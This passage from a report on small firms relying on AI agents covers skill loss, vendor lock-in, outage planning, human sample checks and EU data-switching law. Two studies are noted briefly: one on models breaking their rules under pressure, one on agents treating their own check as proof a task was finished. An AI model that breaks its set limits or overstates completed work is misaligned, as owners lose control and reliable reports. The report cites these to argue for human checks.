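*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that the short experiments do not by themselves establish lasting loss of skill. Better evidence is scarce, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), because controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while usage records from AI products cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they can do unaided. The second premise is therefore well supported for people who are still learning and uncertain for experienced ones.

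### Whether the firm would notice

An agent's mistakes are harder to notice than an outage, and finding them depends on the ability to check.

Suppose the agent makes eight wrong entries among the 400 it enters each month. An office manager who can still recognise three-quarters of them misses two a month, or 24 a year. One who can recognise only a quarter misses 72 a year. The ledger would look equally tidy to the owner in both cases. At AccComp, the clients and the tax office noticed the errors before the accountants did.

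Good results with AI can also hide a loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. People who were charged less per request asked more often. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Their results with AI also led to overestimates of how well they would do alone. Logic puzzles are very different from invoices, but the heating firm's owner would make the same kind of guess when judging the office manager by work the agent had helped to produce.

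A firm that no longer understands a task may also become worse at choosing a supplier for it. In the standard work on this, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Riva and colleagues add that absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what individual employees know, because it also depends on how they share their knowledge.

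AccComp had the problem that Cohen and Levinthal described in innovation, but with an ordinary purchase. While it was preparing to change systems, its accountants could not list the functions they needed because they didn't know everything the old program did. According to an accountant in the 2018 paper, the decision-makers left out the function that recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns because they took it for a "luxury feature".

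The heating firm could make a similar mistake when it changes agents. If nobody remembers that the old one subtracted the card processor's fee before matching deposits, nobody will ask whether the new one does. Lost competence also causes lock-in, because staying with the old vendor is safer when the firm can't specify what a replacement must do. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) make the related point that a software provider gains bargaining power as its customer's skills decline.

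### Whether the firm can buy the skill back

Almost every town has accountants for hire, which is a strong objection to the fourth premise in the case of bookkeeping. The heating firm can wait about a month for its books to be reconciled, and that is usually long enough to find an accountant.

Hiring a bookkeeper when the agent fails may also be much cheaper than keeping the skill in-house. Suppose the office manager needs two hours of practice a month to stay able to reconcile the books by hand. At $50 an hour, that costs the firm $1,200 a year. If the agent fails for more than a month once every five years, and a bookkeeper needs 20 hours at $60 an hour to catch up, the firm pays $1,200 every five years. On these invented figures, hiring costs a fifth as much as keeping the skill.

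If its AI agent fails, a firm that no longer has bookkeeping skills can hire a bookkeeper, but only if it can still get at its records and a bookkeeper is available. Neither is certain after a failure that affects thousands of firms in tax season. Hiring replaces the ability to keep the books more easily than the ability to check them, because the firm has to know that it needs help. A firm that can't check its books may not call an accountant until the tax office contacts it about a problem.

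The argument that a firm can hire outside help is much weaker for enquiries and scheduling, where the firm can wait only hours. A telephone-answering service could start the same afternoon, but it could do little more than take names and numbers because its staff wouldn't know the firm's own rules, such as its discount for landlords.

Many small firms have always left their bookkeeping to an outside accountant. When such a firm buys a bookkeeping agent, its staff lose no skill, because they never did the work. The firm now depends on the agent instead of the accountant. If it keeps the accountant for the year-end, somebody qualified still looks at the books once a year and could take them over. The firm is worse off if it drops the accountant entirely, because it loses the only person who could have told it that the agent was making mistakes.

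This reply applies to tax, payroll and bookkeeping, but almost every firm opened with somebody who could answer its customers. The exceptions are the newest firms, which may start with an AI agent answering the phone.

If the agent saves the office manager four hours a day on emails, the manager can spend that time learning to price large jobs or chase late payments. In an ordinary month, those skills are probably worth more to the firm than typing appointments into a calendar. AccComp's accountants liked the program for this reason. Once they no longer had it, one of them was unhappy that work on fixed assets took up most of her day.

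During an outage, new skills make up for lost ones only if they draw on the same knowledge. A 2018 paper by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cites Orellana's finding that automation can replace knowledge of a task with knowledge of the system that does it. An office manager who becomes an expert in the agent's settings is more valuable while the agent works, but that expertise is useless when it stops. A manager who instead spends the time reviewing which quotes customers accepted will still know the firm's prices.

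### Whether the owner's judgement decides the gain

A trial with small-business owners in Kenya suggests that how well an agent works depends on who supervises it, so a firm that loses its own judgement may get worse results even while the agent is still running. Otis and colleagues (2024) gave the owners advice from GPT-4. Shen and Tamkin report that the advice improved results for owners whose businesses already had high revenue and worsened them for those with low revenue.

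The stronger owners may have gained more because they could tell good advice from bad. But revenue reflects more than judgement, since an owner with more cash can afford to act on a good suggestion and survive a poor one. The trial is therefore consistent with the idea that the owner's judgement decides the gain, but it does not show that judgement is the cause. It also tested advice, which an owner can ignore, rather than an agent that acts by itself.

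Customer-support staff showed the opposite pattern. The least skilled gained most from AI, resolving 30 percent more issues an hour, while the most skilled gained little speed and lost a little quality. The AI had been trained on the work of the company's best performers and suggested replies to familiar problems, so novices who followed it were usually right. Advice on running a particular shop in Kenya is not based on a similar record of success, and the owner has to judge whether it fits. By the same logic, the heating firm's office manager needs less judgement to approve a routine booking than to approve a quote for an unusual job.

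Riva and colleagues describe a study by Shao and colleagues in which professionals worked with one of five AI agents in 386 sessions. The most skilled quarter produced better work than the agent alone in 74 percent of comparisons, and the least skilled quarter did so in 27 percent. The method accounts for part of this gap, because the researchers estimated skill from the same results. The less skilled workers' trust in the agents also grew more with use than that of the more skilled workers.

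A larger analysis of 106 experiments, also in Riva and colleagues' review, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and the losses were concentrated in decisions, such as whether to approve an agent's work. If the heating firm's office manager can no longer tell a right entry from a wrong one, the approval step delays every invoice, while the manager misses most of the errors and may replace some correct entries with wrong ones.

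## What a small business can build in to depend less

The heating firm can prepare for losing its agent, but no single measure covers an outage, the vendor's closure and wrong entries in the ledger. A second agent may repeat the first one's mistakes, and the firm still needs a way to answer calls during an outage even if it checks its books every month.

| Safeguard | Failure it answers | What it leaves untouched |
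|---|---|---|
| Master records outside the agent | The vendor closes or suspends the account | Nobody is free to do the work |
| Procedures in plain files | The firm has to replace the agent or the office manager | An outage of a few hours |
| Second provider or open-weight model | The first provider fails or withdraws its service | Causes common to both; mistakes both make |
| Manual mode | Any stoppage, whatever the cause | A long stoppage; enquiries at night |
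| Sample checks by a person | Mistakes that nobody has noticed | Outages; rare mistakes |
| Limits on what the agent may do alone | One very expensive mistake | Outages; small mistakes repeated many times |

### Records the firm can open without the agent

A master record is the copy the firm trusts when two copies disagree. The heating firm should keep its master customer list, price list, calendar and ledger in programs that the office manager can open with the agent switched off. The agent can still read and update them. The firm also needs regular exports of these records, saved somewhere the vendor doesn't control.

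Facts that the agent picks up, such as which landlords get a discount, belong in those records too. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* used 48 made-up histories to test what happens when one small open-weight model takes over another's records. When the records had a fixed set of fields, each model answered questions as accurately from the other's records as from its own. Free-form notes were much less dependable. One model's accuracy was 13.3 percentage points lower with the other's notes than with its own, while the other's was 9.9 points higher, mainly because one of them took better notes, keeping about 86 percent of the necessary facts compared with 65 percent.

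A firm can't repair poor notes by having a new model rewrite them, because rewriting can't restore facts the notes left out. In the same experiments, rewritten notes never brought a model back to 90 percent of the accuracy it had with its own notes. Rebuilding the notes from the original history worked in 34 of 48 cases, at a typical cost of 76 cents each, but only when one of the two models did the rebuilding. The other ran out of space before it finished. The heating firm should therefore keep the original emails and invoices even after the agent has summarised them.

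Exports tend to fail because nobody has tried to use one. The file may list every invoice but not which ones are unpaid, or it may sit in an online folder that opens only with the suspended account's login. A business can test its latest export in about half an hour by opening it on a computer with no link to the vendor, picking five customers, and trying to invoice each of them from the file alone.

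The firm also has to decide how often to export. If the agent records 12 jobs a day, a failure could leave 60 jobs to piece together from technicians' phones with weekly exports, but only 12 with nightly exports. Older copies are worth keeping because an export made after the agent has garbled the price list will contain the garbled version.

### Procedures in plain files

A plain text file of procedures can serve a new agent, a new office manager or a temp. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a template that would suit the heating firm: when to use the procedure, what must be in place first, the steps in order, the common mistakes, and how to confirm the job is done. For a boiler in an attic, the instructions might be to add the access charge, avoid sending a trainee, and check that the booking names a technician who can work at height.

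On 26 computer tasks, Jiang and colleagues found that an agent succeeded 79 percent of the time with such a file, 62 percent with tidied logs of past attempts, and 50 percent with neither. In a broader comparison of 528 matched sets of runs, the success rates were 62 percent with a file and 59 percent without any help, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent misapplied or ignored the procedure in 10 percent of the runs with a file.

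Who writes the file also matters. In *SkillsBench* (2026), curated procedures raised agents' success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points, while procedures agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 8 to 12. In *SkillCraft* (2026), however, procedures written by Claude worked every time for all four models tested, though on only eight tasks. Claude wrote them while doing the tasks, so the source material may explain the difference. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that procedures drawn from several models' attempts led to 73 percent accuracy, compared with 36 to 59 percent for those drawn from one model's.

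The heating firm could have its agent draft each procedure from a month of completed jobs and then have the office manager correct the draft, since the manager will know about exceptions that didn't come up that month. It also helps to keep facts about the business separate from workarounds for the current agent. "Landlords get 10 percent off labour" will be true whichever product the firm uses. A correction for one model's habits, such as the limit of two appointment times, may not suit the next model, so the firm should try the new model without that correction.

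These files go out of date. If the owner tells the agent about a price change but nobody updates the file, a replacement will quote the old price. The file should point to the master price list and contain no prices.

### How well instructions work on another model

Most instructions keep working when the model changes, but some tasks get worse, and it is hard to predict which.

The most realistic evidence comes from Verint, which sells customer-service software. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) describes how the company replaced the model in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has to do this about every 12 months. Its old prompt worked "surprisingly well" on most of the 11 candidate models, and rewriting it in three different ways brought no clear improvement. But two models could not keep to the required output format,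 and a third gave correct answers 9.3 percentage points less often on the company's own test set, which had only 51 questions. The old model was from an earlier generation, so most of the candidates had the advantage of being better models.

Prompts that researchers tune closely to one model don't reliably carry over to another. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a prompt tuned for one model made others 1.4 percent less accurate on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned on chess puzzles helped a different model in 31 of 49 transfers and hurt it in 16. A business owner's instructions should carry over more easily because they are mostly facts about the business.

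A model's average score can rise even as its answers to some questions get worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models the same 900 questions, 50 times each, to separate real changes from luck. They compared the models in pairs on three kinds of question. In all nine comparisons, the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4 and 15 percent of the questions, even when its average score rose. If the heating firm handles 40 kinds of request, an upgrade at those rates would make the agent worse at two to six of them. The true number is probably lower, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose hard tests on which the models were inconsistent.

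In one comparison, the newer model scored 3.9 points lower at following instructions, but almost all of the loss disappeared when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A customer wouldn't care whether the date on an invoice reads "3 March" or "03/03", but the accounting program might reject the invoice because of it.

When a business switches to a new model, the wording of its instructions can affect how much the change disrupts them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a search result answers a query. After a move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, 28 percent of judgements got worse with one prompt and 11.5 percent with another. In other model families the second prompt was usually the more fragile, so an owner can't just copy the style that did best in someone else's test. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level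 LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports, in its title, that no single warning sign identifies the affected answers in advance, so the firm has to test the new model on its own tasks.

Changing the agent product can matter more than changing the model. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models in different agent products on 63 hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 57 percent of the tasks in one product and 30 percent in another, while the same change of product raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 49 to 60 percent. Part of the reason was how each product handled errors. One set no time limit on commands, so some runs waited indefinitely for a reply. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) found a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 92 percent in one product and 70 percent in another, but the score of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 hardly changed.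 Office work is easier than these tasks, but an owner still can't judge a backup product by the model it uses.

The work history a firm passes to a new model can also change how that model behaves. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. A stronger model that received a weaker one's full history picked up its habits, such as checking its work less often, and completed 24 percent of the remaining tasks. With a summary instead, it completed 30 percent, still less than with a history of its own. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, it completed 29 percent with the full history and 15 percent with a summary. For the heating firm, this suggests giving a cheap emergency backup the complete record of recent jobs, and giving a better permanent replacement a summary.

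### A second provider or an open-weight model

If the heating firm pays $50 a month for a second booking agent, it should connect the agent to the calendar, load the instructions, and leave it switched off until the first one fails. The second agent should run on a different company's model and, if possible, a different cloud, so that a single fault doesn't stop both. TechTarget's *7 best practices to avoid AI vendor lock-in* advises businesses to test alternative providers before they need them. Much of its other advice, such as building AI systems in interchangeable modules, is for companies that write their own software.

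The office manager could test the backup on 20 past enquiries whose right answers the firm already knows. The test can rule out a bad backup but can't prove that one is good. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, the score on a 20-question check differed from the score on the full test by about 10 percentage points on average. A backup that gets only 11 enquiries right is a poor choice. One that gets 19 right might still make mistakes in a tenth of real bookings. The manager should repeat the test each quarter, because the backup's model can also change.

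An open-weight model reduces dependence on any one host, because anyone can download its files and several companies can offer it. A vendor can move from one host to another without changing how the agent behaves. The firm could also run the model on a computer in its own office, but somebody would have to maintain that computer, and the firm would still need the agent product and its connectors. For a firm without IT staff, it is more practical to choose a vendor that can run its product on an open-weight model from more than one host.

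Routing platforms such as OpenRouter let a business send work to another model when one fails, but few businesses use them directly. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (September 2026) reports that 6.4 percent of businesses that spend on AI use such platforms, or 3.6 percent of all businesses in its data. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) put the share of AI spenders using them at 4.5 percent in January. Ramp tracks these platforms to estimate the use of open models, and many customers probably use them to save money, so the share with a tested backup there is likely below 6.4 percent. But the figure also leaves out firms whose vendors switch models for them.

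These customers are very different from the heating firm. In June their median spending on AI was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the typical business that pays for AI. A router can also become a shared weak point. Ramp (2026) found that in October, 71 percent of its customers that paid for this type of service used OpenRouter.

### Working by hand

Manual mode works for every kind of stoppage because staff don't need to know the cause to use it. Besides the printed calendar, price list and invoice template, the heating firm's kit needs a pad of booking forms and a sheet explaining how to redirect the phone and sign in to each program. It also needs a rule for when to switch, such as when no reply has gone out for an hour during the working day.

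The first step should be to pause the agent. Otherwise, when service returns at noon, the agent may work through the morning's emails and book customers the office manager has already booked. Somebody also has to enter the paper bookings into the calendar before the agent starts again.

This plan fails if the only person who can carry it out is on holiday or has forgotten the steps after two years of supervising the agent. A drill reveals both problems. On a quiet morning, the manager pauses the agent for two hours and uses only the kit to answer real enquiries, send an invoice and match ten deposits. The manager writes down anything the kit lacked, such as a working password or the charge for a boiler in an attic. If the owner and the manager take turns, two people stay in practice without extra drills.

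Managing without the agent is much easier on a quiet morning than during a January outage, though. Two people can probably cover for a few days, but they can't answer the phone all night. If the agent is down for several weeks, the kit only gives the firm time to set up another agent or hire a temp.

### Checking samples and setting limits

An agent can't be the only judge of its own work. Li and colleagues found that many failures came at the end of a task, when the agent treated its own check as proof that it had finished. The heating firm's office manager could take ten bank deposits a month, match them to invoices without looking at the agent's answers, and then compare the results with the agent's. This takes about half an hour and catches mistakes. It also keeps the manager in practice, which reading through finished entries might not.

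Checking ten entries a month is enough to find a common mistake eventually. If the agent gets 5 percent of entries wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is 40 percent in the first month and 95 percent within six months. If it gets one entry in 200 wrong, the chance is only 26 percent after six months. The manager should also look at every entry above a certain amount, because a rare mistake matters most when it is large. If nobody at the firm can do the matching by hand any more, an outside bookkeeper could do the check. Two hours a quarter at $60 an hour would cost $480 a year.

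Limits reduce the damage from mistakes that checks miss. Suppose the agent may refund up to $100 without approval, can make at most five refunds a day, and somebody reviews the refunds every Friday. It can then wrongly pay out at most $2,500 in a working week. Without a limit, one misplaced decimal point could turn a $45 refund into $4,500. The firm should require approval for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as deleting invoices, changing prices, or writing to every customer at once.

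A limit on what an agent can do is more dependable as a product setting than as a written instruction. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often three models still followed their rules after pressure to break them. The rates ranged from 93.8 to 97.1 percent. Switching from the best model to the worst would roughly double the number of broken rules, from 2.9 to 6.2 in every hundred tests. If the product blocks the agent from sending refunds, the block holds whichever model the agent uses.

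Too many limits on an agent defeat their purpose. An office manager who has to approve 40 replies a day may stop reading them. The firm can let the agent make ordinary bookings alone, since staff can correct a wrong one by phone.

### What a drill is worth

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that an agent failure costs the heating firm half its takings for ten working days. At $4,000 a day, the firm would lose $20,000, so the average loss is:

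0.05 × ($4,000 × ½ × 10) = $1,000 a year

A two-hour drill every quarter for four people, at $50 an hour, costs $1,600 a year. The average loss is $1,000 a year, so the drill would lose money even if it prevented the entire loss. The same drill for one person costs $400 a year and breaks even if it prevents 40 percent of the loss. If it prevents half, it saves $500 a year on average, which leaves the firm $100 better off.

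The result is sensitive to the assumptions. A lost job also saves the firm the cost of parts. If parts make up 30 percent of revenue, the loss falls to $14,000 and the yearly average to $700, so drilling that halves it saves $350 but costs $400. The firm could then cut back to one drill a year, for $100, since the first drill is likely to find most of the missing passwords and out-of-date prices.

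An average loss of $1,000 a year is a poor guide if the loss would close the firm. Suppose two firms normally break even, but one has $100,000 in the bank and the other has $15,000. Both lose $2,000 a day during the ten-day stoppage while their wages and rent stay the same. The first still has $80,000 at the end. The second runs out of money on the eighth day and may have to close if it can't borrow.

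If that second business is worth $300,000 to its owner, a 5 percent chance of losing it costs $15,000 a year on average, 15 times the figure for takings alone. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such stoppage is about 40 percent. A drill that halves the loss would leave the firm open with $5,000 in the bank, so even the $1,600 drill is cheap for this owner.

Cash can provide similar protection. An extra $10,000 in the bank, or a credit line of that size arranged in advance, would carry the second firm through ten days. Unlike a booking drill, it would also help after a burst pipe or a stolen van. But it wouldn't bring back customers who called another company because nobody answered.

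### When accepting the dependency makes sense

Doing almost none of this may be a sensible choice. Nobody has measured how often small firms lose an agent for ten days, and the 5 percent above is only an assumption. The AWS outage of October 2025 lasted about 15 hours, and Bench's platform was closed for three days. If the true chance is 1 percent, the average loss is $200 a year, and the $400 drill costs twice the most it could save on average.

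A manager who spends eight hours a year on drills could spend them chasing unpaid invoices instead. If that brought in $1,000 the firm would never otherwise have collected, it would be worth more than the drills in nearly every year. Small firms already accept that they can't work without electricity, a phone line or a bank, and few keep a backup for each. Backups also need upkeep, and one that nobody maintains may be worse than none because the owner counts on it.

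A firm risks little by depending on an AI that only writes adverts, or only reconciles books that its accountant can open. Accepting the dependency is much riskier for a firm with little cash if the agent alone answers its customers. It is also risky for any firm that keeps the only copy of its records inside the agent.

### Where to spend first

The table ranks the measures for the heating firm by how much protection each gives for the money. It counts staff time at $50 an hour, and the hours and prices are invented.

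| Rank | Measure | First-year cost | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nightly export, tested each quarter | $200 | A temp, a bookkeeper and a new agent all need the records |
| 2 | Limits in the product's settings | $100 | Two hours' work prevents the most expensive mistakes |
| 3 | Manual kit and quarterly drill for one person | $500 | Works whatever caused the stoppage |
| 4 | Monthly check of ten entries | $300 | Finds common errors and keeps a skill in use |
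| 5 | Procedures in plain files | $600 | Shortens a move, but does little in the first hours of an outage |
| 6 | Second agent, tested each quarter | $1,600 | Covers nights, but can fail together with the first |
| 7 | Open-weight model on the firm's own computer | $5,000 | Replaces one layer and needs a contractor |

The first four measures cost $1,100 in the first year, slightly more than the $1,000 average loss from a ten-day stoppage. But they also protect against wrong entries and lost records, which the $1,000 figure doesn't include. An owner who will spend only $200 should buy the export.

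The order depends on what the agent does. If half of the firm's bookings arrive at night, when nobody is awake to use the manual kit, the second agent moves up to third. If the office manager is about to retire, the procedures should come first, while the manager can still correct the draft.

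## What vendors, standards and law would have to provide

The heating firm can export its records every night, but only the ones its vendor allows. It can't negotiate the contract, and it can't confirm that a backup agent runs on a different model or cloud if neither vendor names its suppliers. Solutions to these problems have to come from vendors, technical standards shared across vendors, or the law.

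### Whom the EU's switching rules cover

Since 12 September 2025, the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) has given customers of "data processing services" the right to move to another provider. It covers providers anywhere in the world, as long as the customer is in the EU. A heating firm in Cork could use it against a Californian vendor, but a firm in Ohio with the same subscription could not. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act's chapter on switching has no exemption for small vendors.

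Whether an AI agent is a data processing service is less certain. The Act defines such a service as a digital service that gives customers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources, which they can set up quickly with little help from the provider. Its preamble includes software sold as an online service. Oxford Law Blogs concludes that an AI product probably falls outside the definition if users pay for answers and have no control over the computing behind them. Business versions come closer to meeting it if customers can manage their own workspaces, set how long the product keeps data, and run customised models.

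The heating firm's booking agent is somewhere in between, since the owner controls its permissions and connections but not the computing resources it runs on. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the definition as still contested, particularly for online software. A vendor could therefore have a respectable legal argument for refusing to follow the switching rules, and a firm of nine people is unlikely to challenge it in court. The rules more clearly cover the vendor's own cloud supplier, so the vendor may have a right to switch even if its customers don't.

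### How a switch works

Suppose the Act does cover the Cork firm's agent, and the firm gives notice on 1 March.

| Stage | Limit in the Act | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At most two months | 1 May |
| Transition, with the service still running | At most 30 days | 31 May |
| Retrieval of any remaining data | At least 30 days | 30 June or later |

During the transition, the vendor must give reasonable help and warn the customer of known risks to the service. If technical reasons prevent the vendor from finishing in 30 days, it must explain why within 14 working days of the request, and may then take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate. The heating firm would probably need to extend it, because its move takes about six weeks by hand.

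From 12 January 2027, providers can no longer charge for the switching work the Act requires of them, including transferring the customer's data out. Until then, they can charge only what that work costs them. Ending the charges will save a small firm very little. If a cloud provider charged 9 cents a gigabyte and the firm's records filled 20 gigabytes, the fee would be $1.80, compared with $1,650 to $3,000 of staff time. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists other costs that remain, such as paying two providers during the transition and rebuilding features that the new service lacks.

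Vendors have more data to move than small businesses, so they gain more from the ban on switching charges when they change clouds. But the ban doesn't apply when a customer keeps using both clouds, and the old provider can still charge what it costs to transfer data to the new one. A vendor would need to use both clouds to keep a working copy of its agent ready for an outage.

### Whether an agent's memory is exportable

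Customers have a right to their "exportable data", meaning the data they put into the service and get out of it, along with anything their use directly or indirectly generates. The definition excludes the provider's and others' trade secrets and intellectual property, and it does not mention an agent's memory. The table gives a plausible reading for each thing the firm would want to move, though a court might read the definition differently.

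| Item | Exportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, bookings and invoices | Yes | The service received or produced them |
| Instructions the owner wrote | Yes | The customer put them in |
| Notes the agent stored about customers | Probably | The firm's use helped to generate them |
| Approval settings | Unclear | They qualify as "digital assets" only if the firm may use them independently of the contract |
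| Log of the agent's actions | In part | The vendor can withhold data on the service's internal workings if it would reveal trade secrets |
| The vendor's own prompts, and the model | No | They belong to the vendor or the model provider |

The switching chapter has its own definition of the data it covers, and the words "indirectly generated, or cogenerated" describe an agent's notes rather well. A vendor that wanted to keep the notes might cite a passage in the preamble that excludes information inferred by proprietary algorithms, but that passage concerns connected products, such as a boiler that reports its own temperature.

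The right to export the notes doesn't guarantee that another agent can use them. Where no official standard exists, the vendor has to supply the data in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format. Notes that leave out which landlords get a discount would meet that requirement. Only providers of basic computing infrastructure also have to help the customer get comparable results from the new service.

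The rules also help an owner before they buy anything. The contract has to list every category of data the customer can take, and the vendor has to keep an online register of the formats. If the list doesn't include stored memory, the owner can keep the landlords' discounts in a spreadsheet from the first day.

### Protection against unfair terms

The switching chapter covers customers who decide to leave. If the vendor ends the service, customers have to rely on the Act's rules on unfair contract terms about data. Under those rules, a term is presumed unfair if it prevents the customer from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after the contract ends. A term is also presumed unfair if it lets the vendor end the contract at unreasonably short notice, given how easily the customer could move to a comparable service. The vendor can justify short notice if it has serious grounds.

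This protection covers only terms that one business imposed on another, and a term counts as imposed only if the customer tried to negotiate it. An owner who clicks "accept" without asking for changes may not qualify. An owner could email the vendor to ask for 60 days' notice and keep the refusal, which would take five minutes. The vendor would then have to prove that it hadn't imposed the term.

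The Act restricts terms that allow large price changes during the contract, but it doesn't let customers challenge a price merely because it is too high. In an open-ended subscription, the vendor can reserve the right to change the terms if the contract gives a valid reason, the customer gets reasonable notice, and the customer can leave at no cost.

An unfair term doesn't bind the customer, but someone still has to enforce that rule. If a vendor has run out of money and switched off its servers, a successful complaint won't bring back the customer's calendar. The European Commission has also published model clauses that vendors can add to their contracts. They are voluntary and cover online software as well as infrastructure, according to *standard contractual clauses (SCCs)*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A small firm can't make a vendor adopt the clauses, but it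 can prefer one that has.

### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Data Act as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that talks on the final text could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The original rules therefore still apply.

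The Council compromise text that Greenberg Traurig analysed would free small and medium-sized software vendors, and some slightly larger ones, from most switching duties under contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. It would do the same for older contracts in which the vendor had adapted most of the service to one customer. The limits on switching charges would still apply in both cases. A firm that buys an agent now would keep all its rights, because its contract is too recent for either exemption.

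The text would also state expressly that vendors can charge a proportionate penalty for leaving a fixed-term contract early. It leaves open whether a customer can end such a contract early or can only demand its data. An owner offered a discount for paying a year in advance should check the penalty first, since it could exceed the discount. Firms that pay month to month can mostly ignore these issues.

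### The UK and the United States

The Data Act does not protect customers in the UK. UK data protection law lets individuals take their personal data to another service, but gives a company no such right over its price list. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers set up schemes, sector by sector, that require businesses to share data with a customer or a company the customer authorises. Such a scheme could in principle cover small firms' software. For cloud services, the CMA has so far accepted voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft.

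The United States has no general federal law on switching business software, so the firm in Ohio can rely only on its contract, which the vendor wrote. The firm may benefit from the EU's rules if a vendor builds an export tool for European customers and finds it simpler to offer it to everyone. But the firm couldn't insist on access, and the vendor could withdraw the tool.

### What open protocols carry over

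A shared technical standard can help firms in every country, regardless of their contracts. The Model Context Protocol standardises the link between an agent product and another program, such as a calendar. The calendar's connector lists the available actions, such as "find free hours" or "create booking", and describes each one and the information it needs. Any agent product that supports the protocol can read this list and request those actions. If the heating firm changes its agent but keeps its calendar, the new agent can use the same connector on its first day.

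Replacing the calendar program is harder. The new one may offer only a "create event" action with no field for the technician, so the agent could not use it to apply the rule against sending a trainee to an attic. The protocol standardises how an agent requests an action, but each program's maker decides which actions exist.

Instructions also have an open format, Agent Skills, which Anthropic published as a standard in December 2025. A skill is a folder with a text file that gives a procedure's name, when to use it and the steps to follow, much like the procedure files the heating firm would keep anyway. Another product that supports the format can load the folder, but the procedure will fail partway if it depends on a connector the new product lacks.

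Neither standard transfers the owner's permissions. Schedules, approval settings and stored memory also stay behind unless the vendor provides another way to move them.

### Moving memory

Anthropic offers a tool for importing memory into Claude from another assistant. It gives the user a request to paste into the old product, asking for everything stored about them, and the user pastes the reply into Claude. This takes minutes and needs no help from the old vendor, but it works only while the old product is online, and the reply contains only what the old model happens to write down.

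The closest test of this method is the experiment in which two models took over each other's free-form notes. Its results were mixed, and it didn't involve any vendor's import tool. An owner could check a transfer by asking the new agent 20 questions with known answers, such as what a particular landlord pays. If a tenth of the facts were missing, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of getting all 20 answers right (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

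Some researchers want the law to require more. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls for complete portability of AI memory, and for vendors to show users what a system has stored and how it has changed. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* predicts that portability rights and shared standards would weaken the lock-in that memory creates. Neither paper tests its argument. Showing users the memory would help even a firm that never switches vendors, because the office manager could correct a wrong note before it reached a customer.

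Easier export also makes theft easier. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* raises the problem of knowing who is behind an agent's request for data. Anyone who fooled the vendor could get the addresses of all the heating firm's customers, perhaps with notes on where they keep a spare key. The vendor needs to check who is asking, but a check that takes three days could stop the owner from saving the records before a closure.

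A vendor can also allow exports but block the agent that would carry out the move. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that a platform can meet its portability duties while banning automated use of customer accounts. The European Union's Act extends the customer's switching rights to a third party that manages the move. A migration company would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether software the owner runs would.

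### Notice and access to records

A law requiring vendors to give 60 days' notice before closing a product would leave the heating firm enough time for its six-week move, but 30 days would be too short. Relay gave its paying customers 60 days' notice without such a law.

Notice of a new model is harder to guarantee, because the vendor may get little warning itself. OpenAI's proposed cut-off gave Cursor's maker 76 days. If a vendor in that position needed 45 days to choose and test a replacement, its customers would have at most 31 days to try it. It might be better to require vendors to tell customers the date of the change and let them run their own test enquiries on the new model beforehand. The vendor would need some extra computing, but the office manager could find the problem with enquiries about lukewarm radiators before the change.

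A notice rule is least dependable when a vendor runs out of money, as Bench and Botkeeper did. American bankruptcy law lets customers keep using software they have licensed after the vendor fails, but it doesn't require the vendor to keep running the servers that an online agent needs. If the records were copied automatically each night to storage the customer controls, the customer would still have them after the vendor failed.

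Vendors could also set money aside to keep customers' records readable if the vendor collapses. If read-only access costs 50 cents per customer per month, a vendor with 20,000 customers would need $30,000 for three months. That is 1.5 percent of one month's revenue if each customer pays $100 a month. The vendor would have to place the money with an independent trustee, or its creditors could claim it. With such a fund, Bench's customers would have had access to their tax records, but they would still have lost their bookkeepers.

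### Disclosure and insurance

The Data Act requires providers to publish which country's jurisdiction their computers fall under. An owner could learn from this that two booking agents both run in Ireland, but not that they share a cloud. To choose a backup, the owner would need to know each product's model provider, cloud company and region, whether it can switch to another model, and when the vendor last tested the switch. Vendors already know this, so publishing it would take little work. They might object that the list would help competitors and need updating whenever a supplier changed.

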